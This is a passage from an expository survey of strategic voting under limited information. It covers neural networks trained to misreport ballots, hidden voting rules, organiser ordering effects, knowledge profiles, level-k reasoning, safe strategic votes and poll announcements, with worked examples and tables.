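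A voter can also generate random elections that fit what she knows and choose the ballot that does best on average. This cannot prove that a misreport is free of risk, but an expected-utility maximiser does not need such a proof. The method does require probabilities, and *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* notes that describing an arbitrary distribution over the other ballots takes exponentially many numbers, even with two candidates. The paper therefore uses very restricted distributions, and shows that results on the difficulty of manipulation by coalitions can still be related to manipulation by a single voter with such probabilistic information.

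### Teaching neural networks to misreport

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a partly informed voter can gain by misreporting in small elections. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to act as the voter in elections with three to six candidates and 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters.

Each network received the voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of information about the election:

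- the plurality scores
- the order of the candidates by plurality score
- the majority graph
- the majority graph with the contests ordered by margin
- the exact margins
- the winner or winners under sincere voting

The network output a probability for each possible ballot (720 with six candidates). During training, the researchers used the full profile to identify the best ballots and rewarded the network for choosing one of them. The network did not have access to the profile, so it had to learn which ballots work well across elections that look the same to the voter. Once trained, it submitted the ballot with the highest probability, which could be the sincere one.

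Holliday and colleagues scored each ballot by how much it changed the voter's expected utility compared with voting sincerely, divided by the difference between her utilities for her favorite and least favorite candidates. A lottery broke ties. They compared the networks with an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always chooses the best response.

They generated elections in three ways. In the first, each voter's utilities were independent random numbers. In the second, voters and candidates had random positions on a plane, and voters preferred nearby candidates. In the third, the Mallows model, the voters' rankings varied around a common ranking.

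The eight rules included plurality, Borda, the alternative vote and maximin, which Holliday and colleagues call minimax. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. Split Cycle removes the weakest majority preference from each cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

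The networks gained most from manipulating Borda, and they also did well against plurality and Black's rule. Maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. In the two-dimensional spatial elections, even the best networks found no profitable way to manipulate maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson. The alternative vote also resisted manipulation well when information was limited, although an ideal manipulator could gain more from it than from some of the other rules. It was weaker when the network was given the sincere winners, which let the network achieve 30 to 40 percent of the ideal manipulator's gain. Against maximin and Split Cycle, the same information led to a loss or almost no gain.

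In the first and third types of election, sufficiently large networks could exploit all eight rules when given only the majority graph. Adding the exact margins helped little, except against Borda and Black's rule. With six candidates, plurality scores were almost useless except against plurality itself, where the order of the candidates was about as useful as the scores.

These results differ from the immunity theorems because the networks could take risks. Under plurality with ten or more voters and a fixed tie-breaking order, a voter who knows only the majority graph has no dominating manipulation. Yet networks given the majority graph still gained on average by manipulating plurality, in a set of elections that included many with ten or more voters. An organiser who relied on the theorem would underestimate how much a voter willing to gamble can gain.

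Under Nanson's rule, deciding whether a ballot can elect a given candidate is NP-hard if the number of candidates is unlimited. The study's networks nevertheless learned to profit from misreporting under this rule in the first and third types of election. These elections had at most six candidates, so this does not contradict the hardness result, but it shows that the result gives a small committee little protection.

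The networks' failures are weaker evidence than their successes, since another design or more training might have found a strategy that these networks missed. The experiments also had only one strategic voter. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, an ideal manipulator could gain more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

### Hiding the voting rule

An organiser can also keep voters uncertain about the rule. Elkind and Erdélyi give the example of a university department that asks graduate students to rank applicants for a faculty job without telling them how the hiring committee will use the rankings. Another is a conference whose reviewers rank the remaining papers before the chair has decided how to combine the rankings.

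Holliday and Pacuit model this with a set of rules that the voter considers possible. To isolate the effect, they assume that she knows all the other ballots. In one of their examples, five voters have these rankings:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 4 | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| 5 | *a* | *c* | *b* |

Under the alternative vote, sincere voting eliminates *b* first and elects *a*, voter 1's worst result. She can get *c* eliminated and *b* elected instead only by submitting *b*, *a*, *c* or *b*, *c*, *a*. Under Borda, sincere voting elects *c*, her favourite, whereas the first misreport elects *a* and the second produces a three-way tie. If she cannot tell which of the two rules the organiser will use, she has no safe misreport.

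Adding more rules can change her decision. Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, gives the same winners here as the alternative vote. If all three rules are equally likely, the misreport *b*, *a*, *c* is more likely to help her than to harm her, because it helps under two rules and hurts under one. But if she values *c*, *b* and *a* at 2, 1 and 0, both ballots have the same expected utility, because she loses twice as much under Borda as she gains under each of the other rules.

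Whether hiding the rule deters misreporting depends on how cautious voters are. Very cautious voters misreport only if doing so improves the result under every rule they consider possible. With three candidates and four such voters, at least one would misreport in 25 percent of profiles if they know the rule is Borda, in 15 percent if they know it is Nanson, and in none if they know only that it is one of the two. Holliday and Pacuit proved that with three candidates and more than four voters, no such voter would misreport if she cannot tell whether the rule is Borda or Nanson, or whether it is Borda or Baldwin.

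This protection can fail when there are more candidates. Suppose one voter ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, another ranks *b*, *d*, *c*, *a*, and two rank *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*. Ten of the eleven rules in the study elect *c*. If the first voter instead submits *b*, *d*, *c*, *a*, all ten produce a tie between *b* and *c*. She prefers this tie to an outright win for *c*, so she can gain by misreporting without knowing which of the ten the organiser will use.

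A voter who misreports whenever it might help and cannot hurt can have more reason to do so when she is uncertain about the rule. She has no reason to misreport if she knows the rule and her ballot cannot affect the result, but she gains one if another rule is also possible and a misreport would help under it. With three candidates and seven voters, more profiles allow such a safe misreport when voters are unsure whether the rule is Borda or the alternative vote than when they know it is either one. But with six voters, uncertainty between the alternative vote and Coombs, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places, leaves fewer such profiles than either rule alone.

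Voters may also guess the rule from the organiser's decision to hide it. With six voters, hiding whether the rule is Borda or the alternative vote reduces safe misreporting compared with announcing Borda, but increases it compared with announcing the alternative vote. Holliday and Pacuit note that a voter who knows this can infer that the organiser plans to use Borda, since an organiser planning to use the alternative vote would gain nothing by hiding it.

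Hiding the voting rule does not usually make manipulation computationally hard. Elkind and Erdélyi proved that the algorithm for manipulating a single known rule also works for any finite list of rules, provided it works for each rule separately. At each position on the ballot, the voter chooses a candidate who would score less than the voter's preferred candidate under every rule on the list. Elkind and Erdélyi also constructed two rules that are easy to manipulate separately but hard to manipulate together. Each is the alternative vote with an added condition that if a ballot has a particular order of three candidates at the bottom, its top candidate wins. The two rules require different orders, so a voter who wants to succeed under both has to manipulate the alternative vote itself, which is computationally hard. No organiser would use such rules, and the theorem covers most of the rules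 used in practice.

### Who loses by secrecy

Conitzer and colleagues call limiting the manipulator's information "a promising way to prevent strategic voting". The theorems support this if nobody has any information, but some voters may have more than others, through private polls or friends on the committee.

In the earlier plurality election, one voter ranks *a* first and the other two rank *b*, *c*, *a* and *c*, *b*, *a*. Either of those two can stop *a* from winning by voting for the other's favourite. If only one of them learns how the others will vote, she will do so, and whether *b* or *c* wins depends on which of them it is. The informed voter gets her second choice instead of her last, and the uninformed one gets her favourite.

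Computational barriers can also be unequal, stopping only those without the means to overcome them. A voter who cannot work out a useful misreport may be competing with a party that employs analysts, and Holliday and colleagues point out that people could use a neural network to help them manipulate.

Secrecy can also prevent misreports that benefit the group. In the first three-voter example, voter 3's misreport elected the Condorcet winner. With secret ballots, she could not have known that misreporting was safe.

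Hiding the rule also prevents voters from holding the organiser to it. Holliday and Pacuit accept that the method makes the election less transparent at the time of voting, though the organiser can name the rule afterwards and use it to explain the result. They insist that the organiser fix the rule before seeing the ballots. In their five-voter example, an organiser who waited could elect *c* by announcing Borda or *a* by announcing the alternative vote.

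The people who control the information may also have their own interests. In *Do We Care About Poll Manipulation in Political Elections?*, Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski study a polling institute that chooses which scores to announce in order to influence strategic voters. Choosing these scores is computationally hard, even when they must stay close to the true ones. But this is again a worst-case result, so it does not show that polls in ordinary elections are hard to manipulate.

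### When the organiser is the manipulator

Hiding ballots from voters does not stop an organiser who can affect the result in other ways. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* studies an organiser who decides the order in which voters see the options. Each voter ranks the options and finds some of them acceptable. She sees them one at a time and approves an option if it is acceptable and better than every option she has already approved. She is sincere, but she judges each new option against an anchor, the best option so far.

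Suppose five voters find projects *a* and *b* acceptable, but two voters prefer *a* and three prefer *b*. If each voter sees her favourite first, she approves only that project, and *b* wins by 3 to 2. If every voter sees *a* first, the two who prefer *a* approve only *a*, while the other three approve both, and *a* wins by 5 to 3.

A rule is anchor-proof if the order never affects the winners. The paper proves that only constant rules, which give the same result whatever the ballots, are anchor-proof. An organiser who knows the voters' preferences can therefore sometimes change the result under any rule that depends on the ballots.

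The paper uses a strict version of the dominance test to see how much the organiser needs to know. She can manipulate if some order is at least as good for her as every other order in all the profiles she considers possible, and better than some other order in at least one of those profiles. With no information, she has no such order under approval voting, which elects the option with the most approvals. The same holds for any rule that elects only options everyone approves, if there are any, and declares a tie between all options if everyone approves all of them.

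An organiser can sometimes manipulate the result knowing only how many voters find each alternative acceptable. Suppose all five voters find *a* acceptable and four find each of *b* and *c* acceptable. If she shows *a* first, everyone approves *a*, and nothing else can get five approvals. This works even if *a* is nobody's favourite. Suppose one voter ranks *c*, *a*, *b* and rejects *b*, another ranks *b*, *a*, *c* and rejects *c*, and the other three rank *b*, *c*, *a* and accept all three. If each voter saw her favourite first, *b* would win by 4 to 1, but showing *a* first elects *a*.

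The number of first places each candidate gets can also be enough, but the example in the proof is less worrying. Everyone in the example ranks *a* first, and the organiser makes *a* the only winner by showing *a* first, whereas another order might have produced a tie.

The result for an organiser with no information offers weaker protection than it seems to, because it requires an order at least as good as every alternative. Under approval voting, moving *a* to the front without otherwise changing the order never takes an approval from *a* or gives one to a rival. An organiser who cares only about whether *a* wins can therefore help *a* without knowing anything about the voters. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes an organiser who ranks all possible sets of winners and might care which rival wins if *a* does not.

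Random orders would remove the organiser's control. According to the paper, however, they may raise concerns about transparency and legitimacy, and a group may want a result that doesn't depend on the draw. Publishing one fixed order in advance would at least let voters see which option has the advantage of coming first.

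## What voters know about one another's knowledge

A voter who expects everyone else to vote sincerely needs information only about their rankings. If the others might misreport their rankings too, what they know also matters, because it affects how they will vote. In one of the earlier plurality elections, two voters could each stop *a* from winning by voting for the other's favourite, but *a* won if both did so. Each would therefore like to know whether the other has noticed this opportunity. Logicians call knowledge about other people's knowledge higher-order knowledge.

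### Same rankings, different knowledge

Bakhtiari and colleagues use the example of a sister and brother, Leela and Sunil, who vote by plurality on which film to watch. The candidates are *Alice in Wonderland* (*a*), *Brave* (*b*) and *Cars* (*c*). Leela ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and Sunil ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Their mother breaks ties in the order *b*, *a*, *c*.

Suppose Leela knows both rankings but not whether Sunil knows hers. In one situation, *s*, he knows it. In another, *t*, he thinks she might rank the films *c*, *b*, *a*, as he does. The rankings are the same in *s* and *t*, so the set of profiles she considers possible has only one member, as if she had complete information. That set leaves out whether Sunil knows her ranking, which may affect how he votes.

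Van Ditmarsch and colleagues solved this problem in 2013 with knowledge profiles, which are built from states instead of profiles. A model (*S*, ~, π) has a set *S* of states, a function π that assigns a profile to each state, and for each voter *i* a relation ~ᵢ that links the states she cannot tell apart. A knowledge profile is such a model with one state marked as actual. Each relation divides the states into separate groups, and the group that contains the actual state is the voter's information set. In the 2019 version of the model, a voter's own ranking must be the same in all states she cannot tell apart, so she always knows it.

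The film example needs a third state, *u*, in which Leela does share Sunil's ranking:

| State | Leela's ranking | Sunil's ranking | States Leela cannot rule out | States Sunil cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | *a b c* | *c b a* | *s*, *t* | *s* |
| *t* | *a b c* | *c b a* | *s*, *t* | *t*, *u* |
| *u* | *c b a* | *c b a* | *u* | *t*, *u* |

As before, a voter knows a statement if it is true throughout her information set, but the statement can now be about what voters know. In *s*, Sunil knows that Leela prefers *a* to *c*. Leela does not know that he knows this, because she cannot rule out *t*, and in *t* he cannot rule out *u*, where she prefers *c* to *a*.

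If every voter knows only her own ranking, the model has one state for each profile, and a voter can tell two states apart if and only if her ranking differs between them. Logicians call this model a hypercube. In it, the voters' ignorance of each other's rankings is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Studies of polls usually make a similar assumption by treating the published information as something all voters know they share, as Smaal (2019) notes in *Strategic manipulation in voting under higher-order reasoning*, a master's thesis in logic.

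### The film election without uncertainty

Give each voter 2 points if her favourite film wins, 1 for her second choice and 0 for her last. Each cell below shows the winner, then Leela's points, then Sunil's. Bold marks the equilibria, in which neither can gain by changing only his or her own vote. The first table is for Leela's actual ranking, *a*, *b*, *c*:

| Leela's vote | Sunil votes *a* | Sunil votes *b* | Sunil votes *c* |
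|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*: 2, 0 | ***b*: 1, 1** | *a*: 2, 0 |
| *b* | *b*: 1, 1 | ***b*: 1, 1** | *b*: 1, 1 |
| *c* | *a*: 2, 0 | *b*: 1, 1 | *c*: 0, 2 |

Voting for *a* is never worse for Leela than her other options. If Sunil votes for his own favourite, *a* wins the tie, so he does better by voting for *b*.

If Leela ranks *c*, *b*, *a* instead, the winners are the same but her points change:

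| Leela's vote | Sunil votes *a* | Sunil votes *b* | Sunil votes *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*: 0, 0 | ***b*: 1, 1** | *a*: 0, 0 |
| *b* | ***b*: 1, 1** | ***b*: 1, 1** | *b*: 1, 1 |
| *c* | *a*: 0, 0 | *b*: 1, 1 | ***c*: 2, 2** |

Both voters now want *c*, and they get it if both vote for it. The other three equilibria elect *b*, which both like less. For example, if each expects the other to vote for *b*, neither can change the result, because *b* wins every tie.

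### When Sunil does not know Leela's ranking

Now suppose that only *t* and *u* are possible, and that Leela can tell them apart but Sunil cannot. Leela can vote differently in the two states, so her plan needs two votes. For example, the plan *ac* means voting *a* in *t* and *c* in *u*. Sunil has one information set, so his plan needs only one vote.

A conditional equilibrium assigns a vote to each voter in each of her information sets so that no voter can improve her worst-case outcome in any information set by changing her vote there. In effect, it treats each information set as a separate player. Formally, let σ be an assignment of votes, and let *W*ᵢ(σ, *E*) be the winner that voter *i* likes least among those that σ produces in the states of her information set *E*. Then σ is a conditional equilibrium if no voter *i* can get a better *W*ᵢ in any of her information sets *E* by switching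 to another vote throughout *E*.

Each cell below shows Leela's points in *t*, her points in *u*, and, after the semicolon, Sunil's points in whichever state is worse for him.

| Leela's plan | Sunil votes *a* | Sunil votes *b* | Sunil votes *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 2, 0; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 2, 0; 0 |
| *ab* | 2, 1; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 2, 1; 0 |
| *ac* | 2, 0; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 2, 2; 0 |
| *ba* | 1, 0; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 1, 0; 0 |
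| *bb* | 1, 1; 1 | **1, 1; 1** | 1, 1; 1 |
| *bc* | 1, 0; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 1, 2; 1 |
| *ca* | 2, 0; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 0, 0; 0 |
| *cb* | 2, 1; 0 | **1, 1; 1** | 0, 1; 1 |
| *cc* | 2, 0; 0 | 1, 1; 1 | 0, 2; 2 |

Sunil votes for *b* in every equilibrium. If Leela votes for her favourite in each state, his voting for *c* would elect *c* in *u* but *a* in *t*, while his voting for *b* guarantees that *b* wins. Voting for *c* would be better for him only if Leela voted for *c* in both states, but then she would want to switch to *a* in *t*. So unless Leela can tell Sunil her ranking, *b* wins even in *u*, where both of them like *c* best and Leela knows it.

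### Adding a third state in two ways

There are two ways to add a third state without a new profile. One is to bring back *s*, in which Leela ranks *a* first and Sunil knows it. The other is to add a state *v*, in which Leela ranks *c* first and Sunil knows it. If *v* is added, Leela cannot tell *u* from *v*, so she knows that she and Sunil agree but not whether he knows it.

In both models, Leela and Sunil each have two information sets and plan a vote for each, so there are 81 combinations of votes. The tables leave out any vote that is never better than some other vote and sometimes worse. Leela therefore votes *a* if she ranks it first and *b* or *c* if she ranks it last, and Sunil never votes *a*. The two numbers before the semicolon are the fewest points Leela can get in each of her information sets, and the two after it are the same for Sunil.

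With *s* added, Leela's information sets are {*s*, *t*} and {*u*}, and Sunil's are {*s*} and {*t*, *u*}:

| Leela's plan | Sunil: *b*, *b* | Sunil: *b*, *c* | Sunil: *c*, *b* | Sunil: *c*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | **1, 1; 1, 1** | 1, 1; 1, 0 | 1, 1; 0, 1 | 2, 1; 0, 0 |
| *a*, *c* | **1, 1; 1, 1** | 1, 2; 1, 0 | 1, 1; 0, 1 | 2, 2; 0, 0 |

Knowing Leela's ranking in *s* doesn't change Sunil's vote. She votes *a* there, so he still has to settle for *b*. The table leaves out some equilibria, but *b* wins in all but one of them.

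With *v* added, Leela's information sets are {*t*} and {*u*, *v*}, and Sunil's are {*t*, *u*} and {*v*}:

| Leela's plan | Sunil: *b*, *b* | Sunil: *b*, *c* | Sunil: *c*, *b* | Sunil: *c*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | **1, 1; 1, 1** | **1, 1; 1, 1** | 2, 1; 0, 1 | 2, 1; 0, 1 |
| *a*, *c* | 1, 1; 1, 1 | **1, 1; 1, 2** | 2, 1; 0, 1 | 2, 2; 0, 2 |

In the equilibrium in the bottom row, Leela votes for her favourite in every state, while Sunil votes *b* in *t* and *u* and *c* in *v*. One can check it by trying every change of vote in each information set:

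| Information set | Planned vote | Worst winner | Worst winner after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, {*t*} | *a* | *b* | *b* if she votes *b* or *c* |
| Leela, {*u*, *v*} | *c* | *b* (in *u*) | *a* if she votes *a*; *b* if she votes *b* |
| Sunil, {*t*, *u*} | *b* | *b* | *a* if he votes *a* or *c* |
| Sunil, {*v*} | *c* | *c* | *a* if he votes *a*; *b* if he votes *b* |

No change improves the worst winner, so this is a conditional equilibrium, and it elects *c* in *v*. In *u*, Sunil does not vote *c* in any equilibrium, including those not shown in the table. Since the rankings in *u* and *v* are identical, this proves that states with the same profile can have different conditional equilibria, which Bakhtiari and colleagues consider a main result of their paper. A theory that predicts votes from rankings alone would have to make the same prediction for both states.

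### How much depends on the worst-case test

Sunil is cautious in *u* because he uses the worst-case test, under which he would vote *b* even if he were 99 percent sure that he and Leela agreed. Suppose instead that he maximizes expected points, expects Leela to vote for her favourite, and thinks she ranks *c* first with probability *p*. Voting *c* then gives him 2*p* expected points and voting *b* gives him 1, so he should vote *c* if *p* is above 1/2. Leela's best reply is to vote for her favourite in each state. In the model with only *t* and *u*, these votes now form an equilibrium, and the two get *c* whenever they both want it.

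His exact values matter too. If a win for *b* is worth *x* points to him, with *x* between 0 and 2, he should vote *c* if *p* is above *x*/2. If he treats the two states as equally likely, he should vote *c* if *x* is below 1. Minimax regret gives the same condition, since he could end up *x* points worse off by voting *c* and 2 − *x* points worse off by voting *b*.

Probabilities also remove an odd feature of the model with *v*. When Sunil plans to vote *b* in *u* and *c* in *v*, the worst-case test makes Leela indifferent between voting *b* and voting *c* in those states, because *b* wins in *u* either way. But voting *c* never hurts her and makes *c* win in *v*, so she should prefer it if she gives *v* any positive probability.

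The main result can also hold without the worst-case test. If Sunil maximizes expected points instead, and *b* is worth 1 point, he still votes *b* in *u* and can vote *c* in *v* when *p* is below 1/2. But when *p* is above 1/2, he can vote *c* in both states, and the difference between the states disappears.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In an equilibrium, each voter's plan is a good reply to the others' plans, but the definition does not explain how she would come to expect those plans. In *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation*, Elkind, Grandi and colleagues (2018) argue that voters often have no similar past elections to learn from, and that all but very simple elections have too many voters for anyone to work out the others' plans by reasoning. They assume instead that voters reason only a few steps ahead.

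Their example is an election by 2-approval, with ties broken in the order *a*, *b*, *c*:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 3 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 4 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

Voters 1 and 2 can each submit *b*, *a*, *c*, which moves a point from *c* to *a*:

| Who misreports | Points for *a*, *b*, *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1, 3, 4 | *c* |
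| voter 1 or voter 2 | 2, 3, 3 | *b* |
| both | 3, 3, 2 | *a* |

Either voter can elect their shared favourite by misreporting her preferences, provided the other reports truthfully. If both misreport, they elect the candidate they both like least. There are two equilibria in which exactly one of them misreports, but these don't help voter 1 decide whether to misreport.

In models of limited reasoning, level-0 voters vote sincerely, and level-1 voters choose their best ballot assuming that everyone else is at level 0. From level 2 up, a voter in the *level-k model* assumes that all the others are exactly one level below her, while a voter in the *cognitive hierarchy model* assumes that they are at various lower levels.

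At level 1, voter 1 misreports. At level 2 in the level-*k* model, she is sure voter 2 will misreport, so she votes sincerely and expects *b* to win. If both voters are at level 2, both vote sincerely and *c* wins. At level 2 in the cognitive hierarchy model, she thinks voter 2 might either vote sincerely or misreport. Misreporting gives her a better result if voter 2 votes sincerely and a worse one if voter 2 misreports, so neither ballot dominates. Elkind and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the levels, so their model allows both ballots, though they say a risk-averse voter should not misreport.

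One reason to prefer the cognitive hierarchy model to the level-*k* model is that many real voters are sincere whatever the circumstances. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader, although most of Nader's supporters preferred Gore to Bush. A level-2 voter in the level-*k* model would assume that no such sincere voters exist.

Extra steps of reasoning can also be hard to compute. A level-1 vote is easy to find under *k*-approval for every *k*. A level-2 vote is easy to find under plurality, and also under 2-approval if level-1 voters change their ballots as little as possible. Finding a level-2 vote under *k*-approval is NP-hard when *k* is 4 or more.

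A ballot alone does not show how far a voter has reasoned. In the four-voter election, a sincere ballot from voter 1 could come from level 0 or level 2. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), an experiment on games other than voting, addresses this problem by asking subjects what they expect others to do. Some subjects who chose the same strategy were classified differently because they stated different beliefs.

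### Whether deeper reasoning makes voters sincere

Smaal used the level-*k* model to ask whether voters would stop misreporting if they took one another's reasoning into account. They may in fact start to misreport because of it. In one of the thesis's examples, two voters rank four candidates under the Borda rule, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. She knows that voter 2 ranks either *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* or *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. Voter 2 likewise knows that voter 1 ranks either *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* or *a*, *c*, *d*, *b*. Voter 1 considers submitting *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*:

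| Voter 2's ballot | Winner if voter 1 submits *a b c d* | Winner if voter 1 submits *a b d c* |
|---|---|---|
| *d c b a* | *a* | *d* |
| *c d b a* | *c* | *a* |
| *d b c a* | *b* | *b* |

At level 1, voter 1 expects one of the first two ballots. In the first row the misreport elects her last choice, so she votes sincerely. At level 2 she works out what voter 2 would do at level 1. If voter 2's true ranking is *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, voting sincerely would elect *a* or *c*, depending on voter 1's ranking. Submitting *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* would elect *c* in both cases, so voter 2 has a dominating manipulation. Smaal assumes that voter 2 uses it, so voter 1 can rule out the first row, and her misreport is certain to elect *a* instead of *c*. Voter 2 could also choose *d*, *b*, *c*, *a*, which would elect *b* or *d*, but voter 1's misreport is safe against that ballot too.

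Under plurality, a second step of reasoning can have the opposite effect. In the earlier three-voter election, voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a* and learns that *a* is winning. At level 1, voting *b* is a dominating manipulation for her. At level 2, she considers that another voter may rank *b*, *c*, *a* and be about to switch to *c* for the same reason. Her sincere vote would then elect *c*, whereas a vote for *b* would produce a three-way tie and elect *a*. Plurality is open to manipulation by level-1 voters who know the winner, but Smaal proved that it is immune if they are at level 2.

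A rule that can be manipulated at level 1 and is immune at some level *k* can be manipulated again at level *k* + 1. Smaal adapted this theorem from Zoi Terzopoulou's work on the related problem of combining people's judgments. If all level-*k* voters are sincere, a voter at the next level expects only sincere ballots, just as a level-1 voter does, and so has the same reasons to misreport. Plurality with a known winner can therefore be manipulated at every odd level and is immune at every even one. An organiser could rely on the immunity only if she knew that all voters reasoned to an even level. Smaal notes that experiments rarely find people using more than three steps, and that a voter may be unsure how far the others reason.

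### Not knowing how many will follow

In a large election a single ballot rarely decides the result, so a voter who misreports her ranking has to hope that like-minded voters will do the same. *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) assumes that she knows everyone's ranking but not how many of the voters who share hers will join her. A misreport is *safe* if it can improve the result for her and cannot make it worse, however many of them join.

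One of their examples has 23 voters and two rounds. The two candidates with the most first-round votes go on to a run-off. Four voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, six rank *a*, *c*, *b*, seven rank *b*, *a*, *c* and six rank *c*, *b*, *a*. The four with the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* consider voting for *c* in the first round, so that their favourite faces a weaker opponent in the second:

| How many of the four vote *c* | First-round votes for *a*, *b*, *c* | Run-off |
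|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 7, 6 | *b* beats *a* by 13 to 10 |
| 2 | 8, 7, 8 | *a* beats *c* by 17 to 6 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 10 | *c* beats *b* by 12 to 11 |

If two voters follow the plan, they elect their favourite, but if four follow it, they elect their last choice. Slinko and White call this overshooting. The four-voter election under 2-approval is another example of it, since voters 1 and 2 have the same ranking.

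A strategic vote can also backfire when too few voters join in. In a Borda election with 41 voters and five candidates, *b* is winning, and ten voters rank the candidates *d*, *a*, *b*, *e*, *c*. They consider submitting *a*, *d*, *e*, *b*, *c* instead, which takes a point from *b* and gives one to *a*. If eight or more do so, *a* wins. If only two to six do, their last choice, *c*, wins because *b* has fallen behind it and *a* has not caught up.

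The risk of overshooting or undershooting may deter voters who cannot coordinate from misreporting, but not every misreport carries that risk. Slinko and White proved that any resolute rule for three or more candidates sometimes gives a voter a safe misreport, provided every candidate can win and there is no dictator. The simplest case, which they call an escape, occurs when the voter's last choice is winning, so nothing her group does can make the result worse for her. Voter 3's misreport in the first three-voter election was an escape.

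A safe misreport may not be worth making. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013), a later version of the paper, points out that a voter who expects enough others to misreport may vote sincerely herself. The definition also ignores misreports by voters with other rankings, which the cognitive hierarchy model includes. This makes safe misreports easier to compute. Under *k*-approval, a fast algorithm finds them for every *k*, including values for which level-2 votes are hard to find.

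### Looking ahead when votes can change

Online polls often let people change their votes after seeing the current result. A voter may then worry more about how others will react than about how they are voting now. In Smaal's example, six colleagues choose a day for a meeting by 2-approval, with ties broken in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*. Sincere votes give *a* and *b* four points each, *c* three and *d* one, so *b* wins. Colleague 1, who ranks *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, moves a point from *b* to *d*, and *a* wins. Colleague 2, who ranks *d*, *b*, *c*, *a*, then moves a point from *b* to *c*. This ties *c* with *a*, and *c* wins the tie-break, so colleague 1 gets her last choice instead of her second.

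Smaal studied voters who foresee one such reaction. They avoid any misreport that would let someone else elect a candidate they like less than the original winner, unless a voter could already have elected that candidate. With three candidates, these voters will still sometimes misreport under every rule that lets each candidate win and has no dictator. The same is true of every positional scoring rule with more than three candidates. Escapes are again easy examples, because no reaction can make the result worse for a voter whose last choice is winning.

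Foresight can help repeated voting settle. If voters consider only the immediate result and always make their best available change, plurality and veto are the only scoring rules under which they are sure to stop changing their votes. Smaal proved that they also stop under Borda with three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking if they cautiously look one step ahead. Surugue and Destercke proved that votes settle under plurality if voters give enough weight to the worst case when judging the current scores. In their example with ten voters and four candidates, voters who treat all nearby scores as equally likely can keep changing their votes forever.

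## How polls and announcements change strategic votes

When a pollster publishes a result, every voter learns it and knows that the others have learned it too. Logicians model this as a public announcement, a true statement that everyone hears. The announcement removes from the knowledge profile every state in which the statement is false. The remaining states keep their profiles, and a voter who could not tell two of these states apart before still cannot.

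### One poll, step by step

In the earlier three-voter plurality election, voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, and ties go to *a*, then *b*, then *c*. Suppose everyone knows voter 3's ranking and knows that voter 2 ranks *a*, *b*, *c*. Only voter 1 knows whether his first choice is *a* (state *e*), *b* (state *f*) or *c* (state *g*).

| State | First choices of 1 and 2 | Winner if voter 3 votes *c* | Winner if voter 3 votes *b* |
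|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | *a*, *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *f* | *b*, *a* | *a* | *b* |
| *g* | *c*, *a* | *c* | *a* |

Before any poll, voter 3 has no dominating manipulation, because voting *b* helps her in *f* but hurts her in *g*. A pollster then announces that *a* wins if everyone votes sincerely. This is false in *g*, so only *e* and *f* remain possible, and voting *b* becomes a dominating manipulation. Voter 2 also heard the announcement, so he knows that voter 3 now has a reason to misreport.

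Next, the pollster publishes the scores. In state *f*, each candidate has one first place, so voter 3 can rule out *e* and knows that voting *b* will elect *b*. In state *e*, the scores are 2, 0 and 1, so she can rule out *f* and knows that her vote cannot change the result.

### What survives new information

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues proved two general results about such updates.

**Proposition 1.** If a voter knows, de re or de dicto, that she has a manipulation, she still knows it after any public announcement.

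*Proof.* Let *E* be her information set before the announcement and *E*′ her information set after it. An announcement only removes states, so every state in *E*′ is also in *E*. If one misreport gives her a better winner than the sincere ballot throughout *E*, it does so throughout *E*′. If each state in *E* has some misreport that does so, then so does each state in *E*′. ∎

**Proposition 2.** A voter can lose a dominating manipulation after a public announcement.

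*Proof.* In state *e*, publishing the scores removes *f*, the only state in which voting *b* helps voter 3. ∎

An announcement can remove every state in which a dominating manipulation helps, but it cannot make the manipulation harmful. So if voter 3 has already posted a ballot for *b* when the scores come out, she has no reason to regret it.

A pessimistic manipulation is less robust. In the earlier example, voter 3 votes *b* to guarantee that *b* wins, knowing that voter 1 votes *b* and voter 2 votes *a* or *c*. If she then learns that voter 2 votes *c*, she does better to vote sincerely, because that elects her favourite, *c*, instead of *b*.

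Proposition 2 is consistent with the comparison lemma, which requires only that some voter still has a dominating manipulation in some situation. Voter 3 loses hers in *e* but keeps it in *f*, so the rule remains manipulable.

### When a voter gains by revealing her ranking

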